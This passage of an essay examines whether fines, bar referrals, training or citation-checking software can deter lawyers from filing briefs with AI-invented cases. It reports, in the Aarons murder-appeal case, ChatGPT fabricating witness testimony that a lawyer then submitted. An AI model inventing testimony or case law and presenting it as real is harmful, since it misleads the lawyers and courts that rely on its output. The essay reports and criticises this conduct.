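Bush, writing for the Sixth Circuit, inferred from the steady flow of new cases that smaller fines had failed. That inference has the same weakness as Kaste's, because cases can increase with AI use even if fines are working. Larger fines might still deter better, but there is reason to doubt that their size is the main problem.

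If a court catches one in ten briefs that contain fake cases, a $3,000 fine costs a careless lawyer an average of $300 for each such brief. Raising the fine to $15,000 or catching half the briefs would increase that average to $1,500. But looking up the 45 or so decisions in the February 2025 brief, at about a minute each, would have taken less than an hour. Even the $3,000 fine should persuade most lawyers to check their citations, if they weigh the fine against the time at all.

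Many lawyers evidently aren't deterred by fines, because they don't realise that anything is wrong. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000 and held him in contempt over a brief in a murder appeal that contained testimony from witnesses ChatGPT had invented. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons said he had expected "a bulletproof summary" of the trial and had not understood how much AI could make up. Justice Shannon Bacon asked him, "Counsel, do you watch the news?" If Aarons was telling the truth, a larger fine in someone else's case would not have helped, because he had not taken in the warning. Kachouroff, however, knew about the risk by August 2025, and it had already embarrassed him and another of Lindell's lawyers, so a heavier first penalty might have made him more careful.

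A bar referral threatens a lawyer's livelihood and, if it leads to a suspension, also protects future clients. The Tenth Circuit sent its *Amarsingh* decision to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, and New Mexico's justices said they would refer Aarons. Wang raised the possibility in both of her orders to show cause but did not refer Kachouroff either time. Lawyers may take such threats less seriously if judges rarely carry them out. Referral also doesn't work against people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose.

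Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, told Kaste that she was designing AI ethics training for interested students. She sees no consensus on the ethics of using AI, except that lawyers must make sure their work is correct. To her, that means reading every case they cite.

Even trained lawyers don't always do this. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who headed the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. One failure doesn't show that the training was useless, since nobody knows how many errors it prevented.

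Courts could also detect more fake citations by checking them with software when a document is filed. Hicks writes that Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, already offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. Such a check would catch many invented cases before a judge relied on them, including those submitted by people who have never heard of Rule 11. Clerks would still have to follow up on false alarms, and someone would still have to read the cases to find an error like *Perrin*.
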